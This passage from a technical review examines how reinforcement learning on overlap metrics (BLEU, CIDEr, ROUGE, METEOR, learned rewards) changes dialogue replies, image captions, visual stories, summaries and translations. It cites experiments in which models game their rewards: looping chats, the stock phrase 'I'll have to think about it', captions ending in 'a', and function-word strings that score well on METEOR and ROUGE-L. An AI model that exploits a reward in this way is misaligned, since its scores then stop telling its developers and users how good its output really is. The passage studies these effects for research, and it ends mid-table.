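This reward also had loopholes. The model began ending its replies with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?", which prompts the other speaker to respond. Some conversations also looped. One repeated three lines: a question about age, the answer "Twelve. What's your name?", and the name "Daniel". Because two speakers alternate through three lines, neither says the same thing in two of their own turns in a row, so the penalty for repetition never applies. Li and colleagues blame the short conversation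 history that the model uses, and say the reward would ideally come from people.

### Learned rewards and stock phrases

BLEU needs a human reply to compare with, so it can't be used for the many messages that have none. In *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, Hao, Liu and Mou (2022) compared two rewards without this limitation. They fine-tuned T5-Base, a pretrained model, on 60,000 message–reply pairs from DailyDialog, a set of everyday English conversations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on a million messages from OpenSubtitles, without their replies.

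One reward came from a regression model trained on the DailyDialog pairs to predict a reply's BLEU score. Its predictions contained errors, and its training signal was poor because most sampled replies had BLEU scores at or near zero.

The other reward came from the fine-tuned T5 itself, which acts as a fixed teacher. Let f(s, a) be the teacher's logit for token a after the text s. The reward for choosing a is

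r(s, a) = f(s, a) − max f(s + a, a′),

where the maximum runs over all possible next tokens a′. The last token of a reply earns just its own logit. BLEU appears nowhere in this formula. It rewards text that the teacher finds likely, one token at a time.

The results below are for DailyDialog, excluding test examples that also occurred in the training data. Self-training means further cross-entropy training on the model's own replies.

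| Training | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, DailyDialog only | 8.96 | 3.69 |
| Cross-entropy on DailyDialog and OpenSubtitles | 8.75 | 3.06 |
| Self-training | 9.10 | 3.73 |
| Predicted BLEU as reward | 10.34 | 4.18 |
| Teacher's logits as reward | 11.02 | 4.30 |

Hao and colleagues report that the duplicates made up over 20% of the test set, and that without them the BLEU-4 score of one earlier system, DialogBERT, falls from 14.61 to 2.16. Older BLEU gains on this data may partly reflect memorised replies.

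The teacher reward produced higher BLEU than the reward that estimates BLEU, which is unusual among the experiments so far. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the teacher reward's more informative signal. When they gave the whole reward at the end of the reply instead of token by token, BLEU-2 dropped to 9.75 for the teacher reward and 9.45 for predicted BLEU.

But the teacher reward is highest when the model always picks the teacher's highest-scoring token, which is greedy decoding. This is because most terms cancel when the rewards for a whole reply are added up, leaving the first token's logit minus the amount by which each later token's logit falls short of the teacher's highest logit at that point. Apart from the effect of a cap on extreme rewards, a model that maximized the total would therefore repeat the original T5's greedy replies and score 8.96 again. The gain to 11.02 came from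 a model that stopped short of that maximum. Longer replies might explain some of the gain, but the paper doesn't report lengths, distinct-n or human ratings.

The paper's printed examples show that a model with a higher BLEU can still give a very short reply. The model trained on predicted BLEU answered "I see." to the message "We can make shipment within one month from receipt of order". The self-trained model gave the same answer, so the reward can't be the only cause. The reply from the model trained on the teacher's logits added that the speaker would have to discuss the matter with their manager.

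The same teacher reward produced the clearest collapse in these experiments. In the runs reported above, the samples came from a frozen copy of the model, which Hao and colleagues refreshed every 5,000 updates. When they refreshed it after every update, as in ordinary on-policy training, the model learned to end most replies with "I'll have to think about it" by its first checkpoint, at 1,000 updates. BLEU rose quickly and then declined when they refreshed the copy every 1,000 updates, and rose slowly and then stopped improving when they never refreshed it.

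Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of exploration, because the model tries fewer alternatives as a phrase becomes more likely. Policy gradients are known to concentrate probability in this way, but here the model settled on one phrase across different messages, so its replies became generic as well as less varied. The replies did not become short, so a check on length alone would have missed the problem. In response to a question about a girlfriend, for example, the collapsed model apologized that it might not be able to make it, then added the stock phrase.

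### BLEU itself as the reward in small talk

Unlike these experiments, Retkowski's (2020) master's thesis from Karlsruhe, *Reinforcement Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Dialogue Systems*, used plain BLEU as the reward. It trained on conversations from a collection of film scripts, using Q-learning, which predicts the eventual reward of each possible next token, rather than SCST or another policy gradient method. Because Q-learning works poorly with large vocabularies, Retkowski cut the vocabulary to between 111 and 806 words and the data to between 1,311 and 18,523 examples.

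Early in training, the model often produced empty replies. BLEU's brevity penalty is undefined for these because it divides by the length of the output, so Retkowski set their score to zero. The model learned from a memory of past replies that included human replies from the start, so it was partly learning to imitate them.

With 401 words, BLEU was 0.81 after training on BLEU and 0.77 after cross-entropy training. With 806 words, the scores were 0.71 and 0.77, respectively. On the 0–100 scale that Wang and colleagues used, these scores would be 71 to 81, while their best system reached 3.97. Scores that high in open conversation suggest that the models were mostly reciting replies from the film scripts. In the 401-word setting, the BLEU-trained model gave the same reply as the cross-entropy model to 81% of the messages.

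The remaining replies show no clear drift towards generic text. For "Are you okay?", the BLEU-trained model generated "I'll be fine" and the cross-entropy model generated "She'll be fine", both of which occur in the data. A model trained on ROUGE showed the consensus effect more clearly. The film scripts contain two replies to "What time is it?", "Why?" and "What?", and the model generated "What Why?". This scored 1.51 in total against the two references, while either real reply would have scored 1.396. Retkowski did not measure reply length or diversity, or ask people to rate the replies.

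Lapan's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) uses SCST with BLEU to train a chatbot on film dialogue. The publisher, Packt, identifies the data as the film-script collection that Retkowski also used. Lapan argues that reinforcement learning suits conversation because "hi" can have several good answers, such as "hello" or "not interested". It also optimises BLEU directly, and SCST supplies a baseline with almost no extra work.

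The first of these reasons is doubtful because cross-entropy training can already spread probability over several good answers. Training on expected BLEU usually favours just one.

The open-ended dialogue projects in Retkowski's review of earlier work did not use BLEU as a reward either. One, by Li and colleagues, used a three-part reward. Another trained a network to distinguish human-written from machine-written dialogue and used its output as the reward.

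There is therefore little direct evidence on how BLEU rewards affect small talk. The claim that they make chatbots more generic rests on the consensus argument, with some support from Wang and colleagues' comparison of finished systems. The brevity penalty's formula and Zheng and colleagues' minimum-length result are the basis for the claim that BLEU rewards lengthen overly short replies. Hao and colleagues did observe policy gradients driving a dialogue model into stock phrases, but their reward did not include BLEU. A fair test would use SCST to train one model on BLEU and another on an uninformative reward, then compare reply lengths, the share of stock replies and human ratings.

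### Bookings and customer service

Task-oriented systems, which book hotels or handle complaints, have a much narrower range of good replies. If a customer asks for a postcode, most good answers contain it. Overlap with the human reply should therefore be a better measure of quality here, and the results are more encouraging.

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, rewarded similarity in meaning to the human reply, measured with BERTScore. The reward was 1 if the score was at least 0.6 and 0 otherwise, as a stand-in for whether a human agent would click on the suggested reply. A reply that partly matches several possible answers can earn nothing, so this reward encourages such blends less than an average of overlap scores does.

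They trained offline, meaning a cross-entropy model generated replies once and all further training used this fixed collection. Their most successful method, the decision transformer, labels each reply with its reward during training. To generate a new reply, the model is given the high-reward label. The table shows the results for a small GPT-2 model.

| Data | Reward before | Reward after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
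|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, retail customer service | 0.276 | 0.321 | 0.135 | 0.155 |
| MultiWoz 2.2, travel and restaurants | 0.130 | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| TaskMaster-3, cinema tickets | 0.446 | 0.460 | 0.360 | 0.359 |

People rated 100 examples on a scale from 1 to 3. Similarity to the human reply rose from 1.98 to 2.36. Relevance to the conversation, which a reply can have without resembling the human one, rose from 2.62 to 2.85. Both gains were statistically significant. In one example, the cross-entropy model asked for an account ID after the customer had said they didn't have one, while the decision transformer did not.

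Sodhi and colleagues' main results don't include reply length or diversity, but one of their tests is relevant to variety. They sampled several replies to each message and kept the best. If training had only made the original model's common replies more likely, the original model should have caught up with the trained one as the number of samples grew. It remained worse on all three data sets.

Online training with PPO did less well. Its reward was 0.274 on ABCD, slightly below the cross-entropy model's 0.276, and it beat that model only modestly on the other two data sets. The reward was also sensitive to the KL penalty, rising from 0.259 with the smallest of three penalties to 0.279 with the largest. Offline training may have been more stable because the model doesn't explore new replies.

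BLEU formed part of the reward in Prajapat and Toshniwal (2024), in *Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The rest was the success rate, which records whether the system supplied everything the user asked for:

reward = 0.8 × success + 0.2 × BLEU + 1

Adding a reward that included BLEU to cross-entropy training raised the model's success on MultiWOZ 2.1 from 82.0% to 84.6% but lowered its BLEU from 17.64 to 16.80. Prajapat and Toshniwal tried seven combinations of weights, and every one raised success and lowered BLEU.

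The formula partly explains this. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a successful dialogue's reward is 0.8 higher than a failed one's, while raising BLEU from 0.17 to 0.27 adds only 0.02. The formula also adds 1, which keeps the reward positive, and there is no baseline. Since the update uses only the model's greedy output, it makes every greedy output more probable, including those that fail, and the reward affects only the size of the increase. Because BLEU contributes so little to the reward, its fall is almost no evidence of what a stronger BLEU reward would do to the replies.

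## Captions and visual stories

Each photograph in COCO has at least five captions by different people, so researchers can compare the variety of a model's captions for one image with the variety of the human ones. Dialogue data usually don't allow this comparison because they contain only one human reply per message.

### Ten captions for one photograph

Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, built a diversity score called Self-CIDEr for this purpose. It takes m captions for one image and computes CIDEr between every pair, scaled so that identical captions score 1. These similarities form an m × m matrix, whose eigenvalues λ reflect how far the captions fall into separate groups. With λ₁ as the largest eigenvalue,

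r = √λ₁ / (√λ₁ + … + √λ_m)

diversity = −log_m r

Ten identical captions give one non-zero eigenvalue, so r is 1 and the diversity is 0. Ten captions with nothing in common give r = 1/10 and a diversity of 1. Five copies each of two unrelated captions score 0.30, and nine copies of one plus a single copy of the other score 0.12.

Wang and Chan compared the score with human ratings of how diverse nine sets of captions were for each of 100 images. The correlation was 0.62, only slightly higher than the 0.59 for a measure based on self-BLEU.

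They then sampled ten captions from each model for each of 5,000 test images and plotted diversity against accuracy, measured by the average CIDEr score relative to the human captions. Models trained with CIDEr as the reward had high accuracy and low diversity, and their ten captions for an image were almost always the same. When the same models were trained with cross-entropy, their ten captions nearly always differed, but many were ungrammatical or off-topic. Human captions were much more diverse than those from the CIDEr-trained models and much more accurate than the cross-entropy samples. Two of the cross-entropy models scored higher than people on diversity, because wrong words also make captions differ.

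Mixing the CIDEr reward with cross-entropy gave intermediate results. With a weight of 5 on CIDEr and 1 on cross-entropy, the models came closer to the human combination of diversity and accuracy. Larger CIDEr weights raised accuracy, but captions began to repeat.

In Wang and Chan's follow-up paper, *Towards Diverse and Accurate Image Captions via Reinforcing Determinantal Point Process* (2019), a captioner trained with SCST had a Self-CIDEr of about 0.2, roughly what seven copies of one caption and three of an unrelated one would score. They replaced the reward for single captions with one for sets, which depends on both the captions' CIDEr scores and their similarity to each other. With sets of two, diversity doubled to about 0.4 and accuracy rose slightly, so policy gradients can preserve more variety if the reward includes it. Larger sets raised diversity further but lowered accuracy,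 and CIDEr with beam search fell from 122.2 for sets of two to 112.4 for sets of seven.

Raising the sampling temperature makes a CIDEr-trained model's captions more varied, but with a worse trade-off between diversity and accuracy than a cross-entropy model offers. Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, found this at every temperature they tried and with several decoding methods, including beam search. A higher temperature would undo the effect if CIDEr training only sharpened the model's distribution, but they suggest that it also leaves the less likely words in a noisy order, so a high temperature brings up bad words along with good ones. A cross-entropy model sampled at a temperature of 0.5 was a better source of varied, accurate captions.

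Changing the decoding temperature alone also changed vocabulary size. A simple cross-entropy captioner used 1,219 different words at a temperature of 0.33 and 4,875 at 1, while its SPICE score fell from 0.187 to 0.144.

None of this matters much to someone who wants one caption per photograph. For that use, the CIDEr-trained version of Luo and Shakhnarovich's attention model scored better on both CIDEr and SPICE. The caption could still be badly formed, or fit many other photographs equally well.

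### Captions that end in "a"

Captions from models trained on CIDEr can break off mid-phrase, as in "a man in a", because nearly any set of human captions contains a phrase like "in a". Rennie and colleagues noticed this in 2016 and counted the end-of-text token as a word when they computed the reward, so that a broken ending lowers the score. Gao and colleagues later did the same.

Many later implementations left the end-of-sequence token out of the training score. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, trained the same captioner both ways from four random seeds. The average CIDEr-D on the test images was 128.9 with the token counted and 130.9 without it. Without the token, 49.6% of captions had a broken ending, and 89.8% of those ended in "a". The evaluation score rose because the usual CIDEr-D computation also ignores the token.

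When Hu and colleagues deleted the fragments before scoring, the average fell by 3.6 points to 127.3. Without the fragments, the captions scored slightly worse than those from the standard method.

Hu and colleagues tested all four combinations of including or omitting the end-of-sequence token in the reward and in the table of n-gram frequencies from which CIDEr-D takes its weights. Only including it in both prevented caption fragments, but omitting it from both gave the highest score.

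A two-point difference is comparable to a year's progress in the field. Hu and colleagues give 129.6 for the best system of 2019 and 131.4 for the best of 2020. When they retrained one 2019 system, AoANet, without the token, its test score rose from 127.6 to 131.0. They also looked for the code of 25 captioning systems published from 2018 to 2022. Twelve counted the token, eight did not, and they found no code for the other five. A paper's printed examples don't reliably show whether its model is affected, because about half the captions from an affected model end normally.

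Counting the token in both places fixes the problem but results in a lower published score. Hu and colleagues also released SacreEOS, a library that generates a short signature describing how a system handled the token, so readers can tell which scores are comparable.

Broken endings occur in other settings too. *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) applied SCST to captioners that write to a requested length, and CIDEr rose while captions ended in "with a" or repeated words ("a a"). *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) lists premature endings among the typical failures of captioners trained on CLIP scores. These scores come from a network that compares a caption with the image, without using a human caption.

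Where reference lengths vary widely, padding can be the bigger problem. *CIDEr-R* (2021) studied Portuguese captions from social media, with one reference per image, and found that models trained on CIDEr-D tended to lengthen captions by repeating words. One caption, translated, described a woman holding "a book with books". The paper proposes a modified metric for such data, and training on that metric produced more descriptive captions.

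### Captions that pick out their own image

A complete and accurate caption can still be generic. A standard captioner described two quite different flower arrangements as "A vase with flowers sitting on a table" in an example from Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Show, Tell and Discriminate*. They added a self-retrieval reward, which depends on whether a caption matches its own image better than other images in the training batch. A separate network, trained beforehand on human captions, gives the similarity s between a caption and an image. The total reward is

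CIDEr − α × max(0, margin − s(own image) + s(most similar other image))

The penalty is zero when the caption fits its own image better than every other image by at least the margin. "A vase with flowers" fits both flower arrangements about equally, so it incurs a penalty that "red flowers in a white vase" could avoid. This part of the reward needs no human caption, so Liu and colleagues could also train on unlabelled photographs. They chose photographs similar to the labelled ones but skipped the most similar, because a correct caption often fits those too.

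| Training | CIDEr | Own image ranked first | Unique captions | Captions not in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr reward | 112.7 | 27.5% | 61.6% | 51.4% |
| CIDEr and self-retrieval, with unlabelled photographs | 117.1 | 33.0% | 72.3% | 61.5% |

The retrieval figures are weak evidence, because they come from the same network that supplied the reward. The rise in unique captions is more convincing, since the reward did not count them. CIDEr rose as well, though only to 114.6 without the unlabelled photographs. With α = 4 instead of 1, CIDEr was 113.7 and BLEU-4 fell below that of the model trained on CIDEr alone. Wang and Chan found that models can exploit this reward too, by repeating distinctive words when the retrieval weight is too large.

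Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022) argue in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* that policy-gradient training makes captions generic by narrowing the model's vocabulary. In their view, it concentrates probability on common words, which a cross-entropy model already favours, and the model loses words such as "docked" that would describe what sets an image apart.

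The table covers one beam-search caption for each of 5,000 test images. The models had a vocabulary of about 9,500 words. Att2in is an older recurrent captioner. The retrieval network was not used in training.

| Model and training | Different words | Different captions | Words per caption | CIDEr | Own image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in, cross-entropy | 689 | 2,845 | 9.2 | 110.7 | 19.0% |
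| Att2in, CIDEr reward | 445 | 2,524 | 9.3 | 117.4 | 16.3% |
| Transformer, cross-entropy | 935 | 3,599 | 9.4 | 112.2 | 26.5% |
| Transformer, CIDEr reward | 753 | 3,433 | 9.2 | 127.7 | 26.6% |
| The same, with simple fine-tuning | 1,458 | 3,959 | 9.1 | 118.7 | 30.6% |
| The same, with weighted fine-tuning | 1,776 | 4,274 | 9.1 | 103.1 | 32.5% |

Training on CIDEr reduced the vocabulary by 35% for Att2in and 19% for the Transformer. Caption length hardly changed, so shorter output does not explain the smaller vocabulary.

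The effect on retrieval is less consistent. Att2in's captions became harder to match to their images, but the Transformer's did not, despite its smaller vocabulary. The vocabulary of a third captioner, UpDown, shrank by 34%, but its retrieval score fell by only 0.7 percentage points. CIDEr training may improve captions' accuracy enough to make up for the smaller vocabulary.

The last two rows are better evidence that vocabulary matters. Honda and colleagues retrained only the CIDEr-trained Transformer's final layer, which turns the network's internal state into word probabilities, for one pass through the human captions. The simple version used ordinary cross-entropy, and the weighted version put more weight on words to which the CIDEr-trained model gave low probability. Both beat the cross-entropy and CIDEr-trained models on retrieval by several points. So the network seems to have learned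 something useful about images from CIDEr training, but its narrow word choice kept that information out of the captions.

Weighted fine-tuning lowered CIDEr by 24.6 points, but human raters did not judge the captions to be worse. On 50 images with five raters each, the captions scored 4.45 out of 5 for correctness and 4.84 for fluency, compared with 4.42 and 4.83 before the weighted fine-tuning. The raters also found them significantly more specific to the image. A rare word is unlikely to appear in the reference captions even when it is correct. Human captions score only 88.4 on CIDEr when compared with other people's captions for the same image, lower than any model in the table.

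### Stories from five photographs

In visual storytelling, a model receives five photographs from an album and writes a short story, usually one sentence per photograph. People write very different stories about the same pictures and add feelings and events that the pictures don't show. By the consensus argument, an overlap reward should work less well for these stories than for captions.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *No Metrics Are Perfect*, trained a storytelling model with cross-entropy and scheduled sampling, then continued training it with each of four metrics as the reward. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

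| Reward | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

Training on METEOR raised the METEOR score by 5.4 points but produced near-nonsense. One story began "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and went on with strings of "they were", "to be" and "of the". Because METEOR favours recall, a model can reliably score by using common words that appear in almost every story. BLEU-1, which also matches single words, rose too. The failure showed up in the metrics that depend on longer or rarer n-grams.

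The model trained on ROUGE-L repeated the nine-token string "we the was a . and to the .". Because ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, function words in a plausible order can match almost any reference. The output is generic because the same string would score about as well for any album.

The model learned little from BLEU or CIDEr rewards, though it did not collapse. The BLEU reward raised BLEU-4 by 0.2 points, and the CIDEr reward lowered CIDEr. Many sensible stories score close to zero on both metrics, which makes the training signal for the policy gradient weak. For example, a coherent story about delicious food at a restaurant had a BLEU-3 of zero because it shared no three-word sequence with its reference, which also described a meal. METEOR and ROUGE-L provided a stronger signal, but training on them led the model to produce nonsense.

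Wang and colleagues proposed learning the reward instead, a method they call adversarial reward learning (AREL). A second network scores each sentence together with its photograph, and training alternates between the two networks. The reward network learns to score human stories above the generator's current ones, and the generator learns to write stories that score higher. If the generator starts repeating a stock phrase, the reward network can learn to score that phrase lower, which a fixed metric cannot do.

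The generator's update also differs from SCST's. It multiplies the gradient of log p(story) by

R(story) − log p(story) − b,

where R is the learned reward, p(story) the story's probability and b a baseline. The middle term gives extra credit to improbable stories. With it, the best policy is no longer to put all probability on the highest-scoring story, but to give each story a probability proportional to exp(R).

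AREL hardly changed the automatic scores, raising METEOR from 34.8 to 35.0 and CIDEr from 8.7 to 9.4, but people noticed much more of a difference. In one test, raters saw a human story and a machine story for the same photographs and had to pick the human one. The evaluation used 150 stories per system, with five raters for each.

| System | Raters chose the machine's story | Raters were unsure |
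|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| BLEU reward | 23.4% | 8.7% |
| CIDEr reward | 13.8% | 5.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 34.3% | 5.2% |
| AREL | 38.4% | 7.4% |

Training on CIDEr made the stories less convincing, while training on BLEU made almost no difference. Most of AREL's advantage over cross-entropy also appears with standard adversarial training, so it probably comes from learning the reward rather than from AREL's particular formula.

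Raters also compared pairs of systems on concreteness, defined as describing what is in the photographs instead of making very general statements. This is close to a direct human measure of genericness. They preferred AREL to the cross-entropy model by 63.9% to 20.3%, and to the BLEU-trained model by 60.1% to 26.3%. Raters did not compare the BLEU-trained and cross-entropy models directly, but these margins give no sign that the BLEU reward made stories more general. This is only weak evidence in BLEU's favour, because the reward changed the scores so little.

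AREL did not eliminate every tendency towards typical content. Parties outnumbered weddings by about 2.8 to 1 in the training stories and by about 4.8 to 1 in the models' stories.

### Captioning with large vision-language models

Current captioners join an image encoder to a pretrained language model, and researchers now often want a paragraph instead of ten words. CIDEr is poorly suited to captions that long. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) tested three of these captioners on photographs whose reference descriptions average 136 words. The original models' CIDEr was 0.00, and retraining them to write longer captions raised it to at most 0.51. The paper attributes the low scores to the larger number of n-grams that can fail to match in longer texts. If the scorer was the usual CIDEr-D, its length term alone would explain the zeros, because it reduces the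 similarity to almost nothing when a 30-word caption is compared with a 136-word reference.

Cross-entropy training on short COCO captions, without any overlap reward, had taught these models to write about ten words per caption. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva lengthened the captions with a simple form of sequence-level training. The model writes a caption, and training then lowers the probability of the end token without scoring the caption. Captions grew to between 21 and 39 words, depending on the model and data set. For one model, PaliGemma, the share of captions that retrieved their own image from among 1,000 street scenes rose from 27% to 59%.

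Some of the added details were false. The rate at which captions mentioned objects missing from the references rose from 3.8% to 4.3% for PaliGemma and from 2.4% to 7.3% for another model, though some of those objects may have been in the picture. Forbidding the end token during decoding also produced long captions, but they were repetitive and incoherent.

Most recent work still uses policy gradients, usually GRPO, but changes the reward. *CapRL* (2025) rewards a caption if a language model can answer questions about the image from the caption alone. *CapRL++* (2026) extends this to video. Both papers argue that an image has many valid captions, and that using a vision-language model as the judge can reward wordiness or brevity instead of accuracy. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) combines a checklist of details with a length term and uses a language model to check individual sentences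 for genericness, so its reward directly includes length and genericness, which were side effects of earlier rewards.

Some recent methods still compare the output with a human caption. *SD-GRPO* (2026) trains on BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, and scores each picture in a composite image separately. *VCap* (2026) also computes its reward from a reference caption. Its loss divides by caption length, a step that Dr. GRPO removes, so a change in caption length may come from this division rather than from the reward.

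## Summaries and translations: higher scores without happier readers

Because they draw on the same full source text, two good translations or summaries usually share much of their content, while two good replies to a greeting may share none. By the consensus argument, rewarding overlap should therefore do less to make translations and summaries generic than it does chat replies. The evidence mostly supports this, but readers found other faults in the ROUGE-trained summaries and noticed no improvement in Google's translation experiment.

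### How far the source text narrows the output

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested the role of the source by shuffling part of a translation data set of 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs, so that many English sentences were matched with unrelated German ones. They trained the same kind of model with ordinary cross-entropy on each version and on film dialogue. In the table, low word entropy means that the outputs keep using the same few words.

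| Training data | Output / reference length | Word entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 81.3% | 7.92 | 1.84 |
| Translation | 98.9% | 9.98 | 27.2 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 96.6% | 9.66 | 21.1 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 92.6% | 9.39 | 17.2 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 74.0% | 4.46 | 0.02 |

Outputs became shorter and blander as the source became less predictive of the target. Even with three quarters of the pairs shuffled, though, the translation model came closer to the right length than the dialogue model did. One limit of the experiment is that shuffled targets are wrong answers rather than alternative right ones. The results support the premise of the consensus argument, but they don't show what a reward would do, because no model was trained on BLEU.

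A source text limits what a model can plausibly output only if the model can interpret it. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) used GRPO with chrF, a character-overlap metric, as the reward for translation involving languages new to the model. The reward rose to 0.68 when the prompt included dictionary entries, example translations and grammar notes, but levelled off near 0.29 within about 50 steps when it included none of them.

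### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, applied SCST to news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. The articles averaged 632 tokens and the human summaries 53. The reward was ROUGE-L. Because a model can raise ROUGE without writing more readably, they also tried a mixed loss, which combines the self-critical loss L_rl with the cross-entropy loss L_ml on the human summary:

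L_mixed = γ L_rl + (1 − γ) L_ml, with γ = 0.9984

Cross-entropy matters more than its weight of 0.0016 suggests, because the two losses differ in scale. If a sample scores 0.05 higher than the greedy summary, its log-probability gets a weight of about 0.05, some 31 times that of the human summary. The updates from samples also vary in direction and partly cancel, while cross-entropy always moves the model towards human-written text.

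Raters then scored summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which system had written which. Five people rated each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

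The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries. Its most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences towards the end. One summary, about a Formula One race, starts with two sound sentences taken almost word for word from the article. It then breaks into fragments like "To lead 2,000 laps" and finally the single words "In" and "And". This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the cross-entropy model's summary of the same article scored 41.6.

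The F1 arithmetic probably explains these endings. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than about a 20% chance of extending the match, and common words like "in" or "and" can often exceed that. So the summary starts with details specific to its article and ends with fragments that would fit almost any story.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. *Reinforced Abstractive Summarization with Adaptive Length Controlling* (2021) points out that even F1, which balances precision and recall, doesn't measure whether a summary is too long for its purpose.

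The mixed loss kept part of the ROUGE gain and got the best ratings. Its lead over cross-entropy was only about 0.3 points on each scale, and the paper gives no significance test, so it is safer to conclude only that the mixed loss avoided the drop in ratings caused by training on the reward alone. On New York Times articles, it kept nearly all of the ROUGE gain, with a ROUGE-1 score of 47.03, compared with 47.22 for the reward alone and 44.26 for cross-entropy.

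Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used a mixed loss on a stronger starting model. The ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE-1 from 39.41 to 39.99 and also raised ROUGE-2 and METEOR. The share of four-word sequences not found in the article rose from 8.8% to 10.2%, so the summaries contained slightly less copied text. Some of the new sequences may be mistakes rather than paraphrases, but a drift towards safe, copied text would have lowered this share.

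They added two more rewards. One was a version of ROUGE that gives important words more weight. The other came from a classifier that estimates whether each sentence follows from the human summary. Very short sentences got misleadingly high scores from the classifier, so they multiplied the score by the ratio of output length to reference length, which rewards longer summaries. In a comparison on 100 articles, people preferred the system with both rewards to an earlier cross-entropy model by 55 to 34 on relevance and 54 to 33 on readability. Nobody rated the model trained on plain ROUGE, so we can't tell from this comparison whether that reward helped readers.

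### Rewards from questions about the article

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) looked for a reward closer to what readers want. They turned sentences from the article into questions by blanking out names, and had a question-answering model fill in the blanks using only the summary. This gives two scores, neither of which needs a human-written summary. One measures how well the model's answers overlap with the right ones, and the other is the probability the model gives to the right answer.

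They set the weights by fitting the human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected:

reward = 0.86 × ROUGE-L + 2.27 × answer probability + 0.64 × answer overlap

ROUGE therefore stayed in the reward, with less influence. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.24 | 17.78 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
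| ROUGE-L reward | 45.62 | 16.30 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Three-part reward, equal weights | 43.36 | 18.06 | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Three-part reward, fitted weights | 42.71 | 17.81 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human summaries | – | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L again had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but this time readability fell sharply. Its summaries often began reasonably and then drifted into nonsense. ROUGE-2 fell by 1.5 points while ROUGE-1 rose by 3.4, so comparing the two would have given a warning before any readers were consulted. The METEOR-trained storytelling model showed the same split between scores for single words and scores for longer sequences.

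The ROUGE and question-answering rewards are hard to compare directly because the runs seem to have weighted cross-entropy differently. The three-part rewards used γ = 0.5, while the ROUGE run appears to have kept Paulus and colleagues' value of 0.9984. If so, cross-entropy had about 600 times more weight relative to the reward in the three-part runs. Scialom and colleagues take the lower γ as a sign that their reward needs less help from cross-entropy, but in their formula a lower γ gives cross-entropy more weight.

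The two three-part rewards are a fairer comparison because they use the same γ. With equal weights, ROUGE-L made up a larger share of the reward, and readability was a point lower. With fitted weights, relevance was 0.4 points higher than with cross-entropy training, and readability was not significantly different. Further training on the test articles, without their human summaries, raised relevance to 6.80.

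### Google's translation experiment

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) is the best-known case of a higher score that readers didn't notice. Google's researchers wanted to train on BLEU but considered it unsuitable for single sentences, so they designed a variant called GLEU. GLEU is the smaller of precision and recall, computed over all n-grams of one to four tokens pooled together.

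In the earlier example about the station, the reference contains 34 such n-grams. The seven-token fragment and the complete sentence about buying bread each match 22 of them, so both have a GLEU of 22/34, or 0.647, whereas BLEU ranked the fragment higher. Under GLEU, wrong words don't lower the score until the output is as long as the reference, so stopping early doesn't raise it. Past that length, precision is lower than recall, and padding lowers the score. The paraphrase about meeting a sister, which had a BLEU of zero, has a GLEU of 0.294.

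Google first trained its translation models with cross-entropy until they stopped improving, then maximised expected GLEU plus 0.017 times the cross-entropy objective, using the average score of 15 samples as the baseline. Averaged over eight models, BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English–French but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 for English–German.

People then rated 500 English–French translations from 0 to 6. These came from ensembles, which combine the predictions of eight models.

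| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
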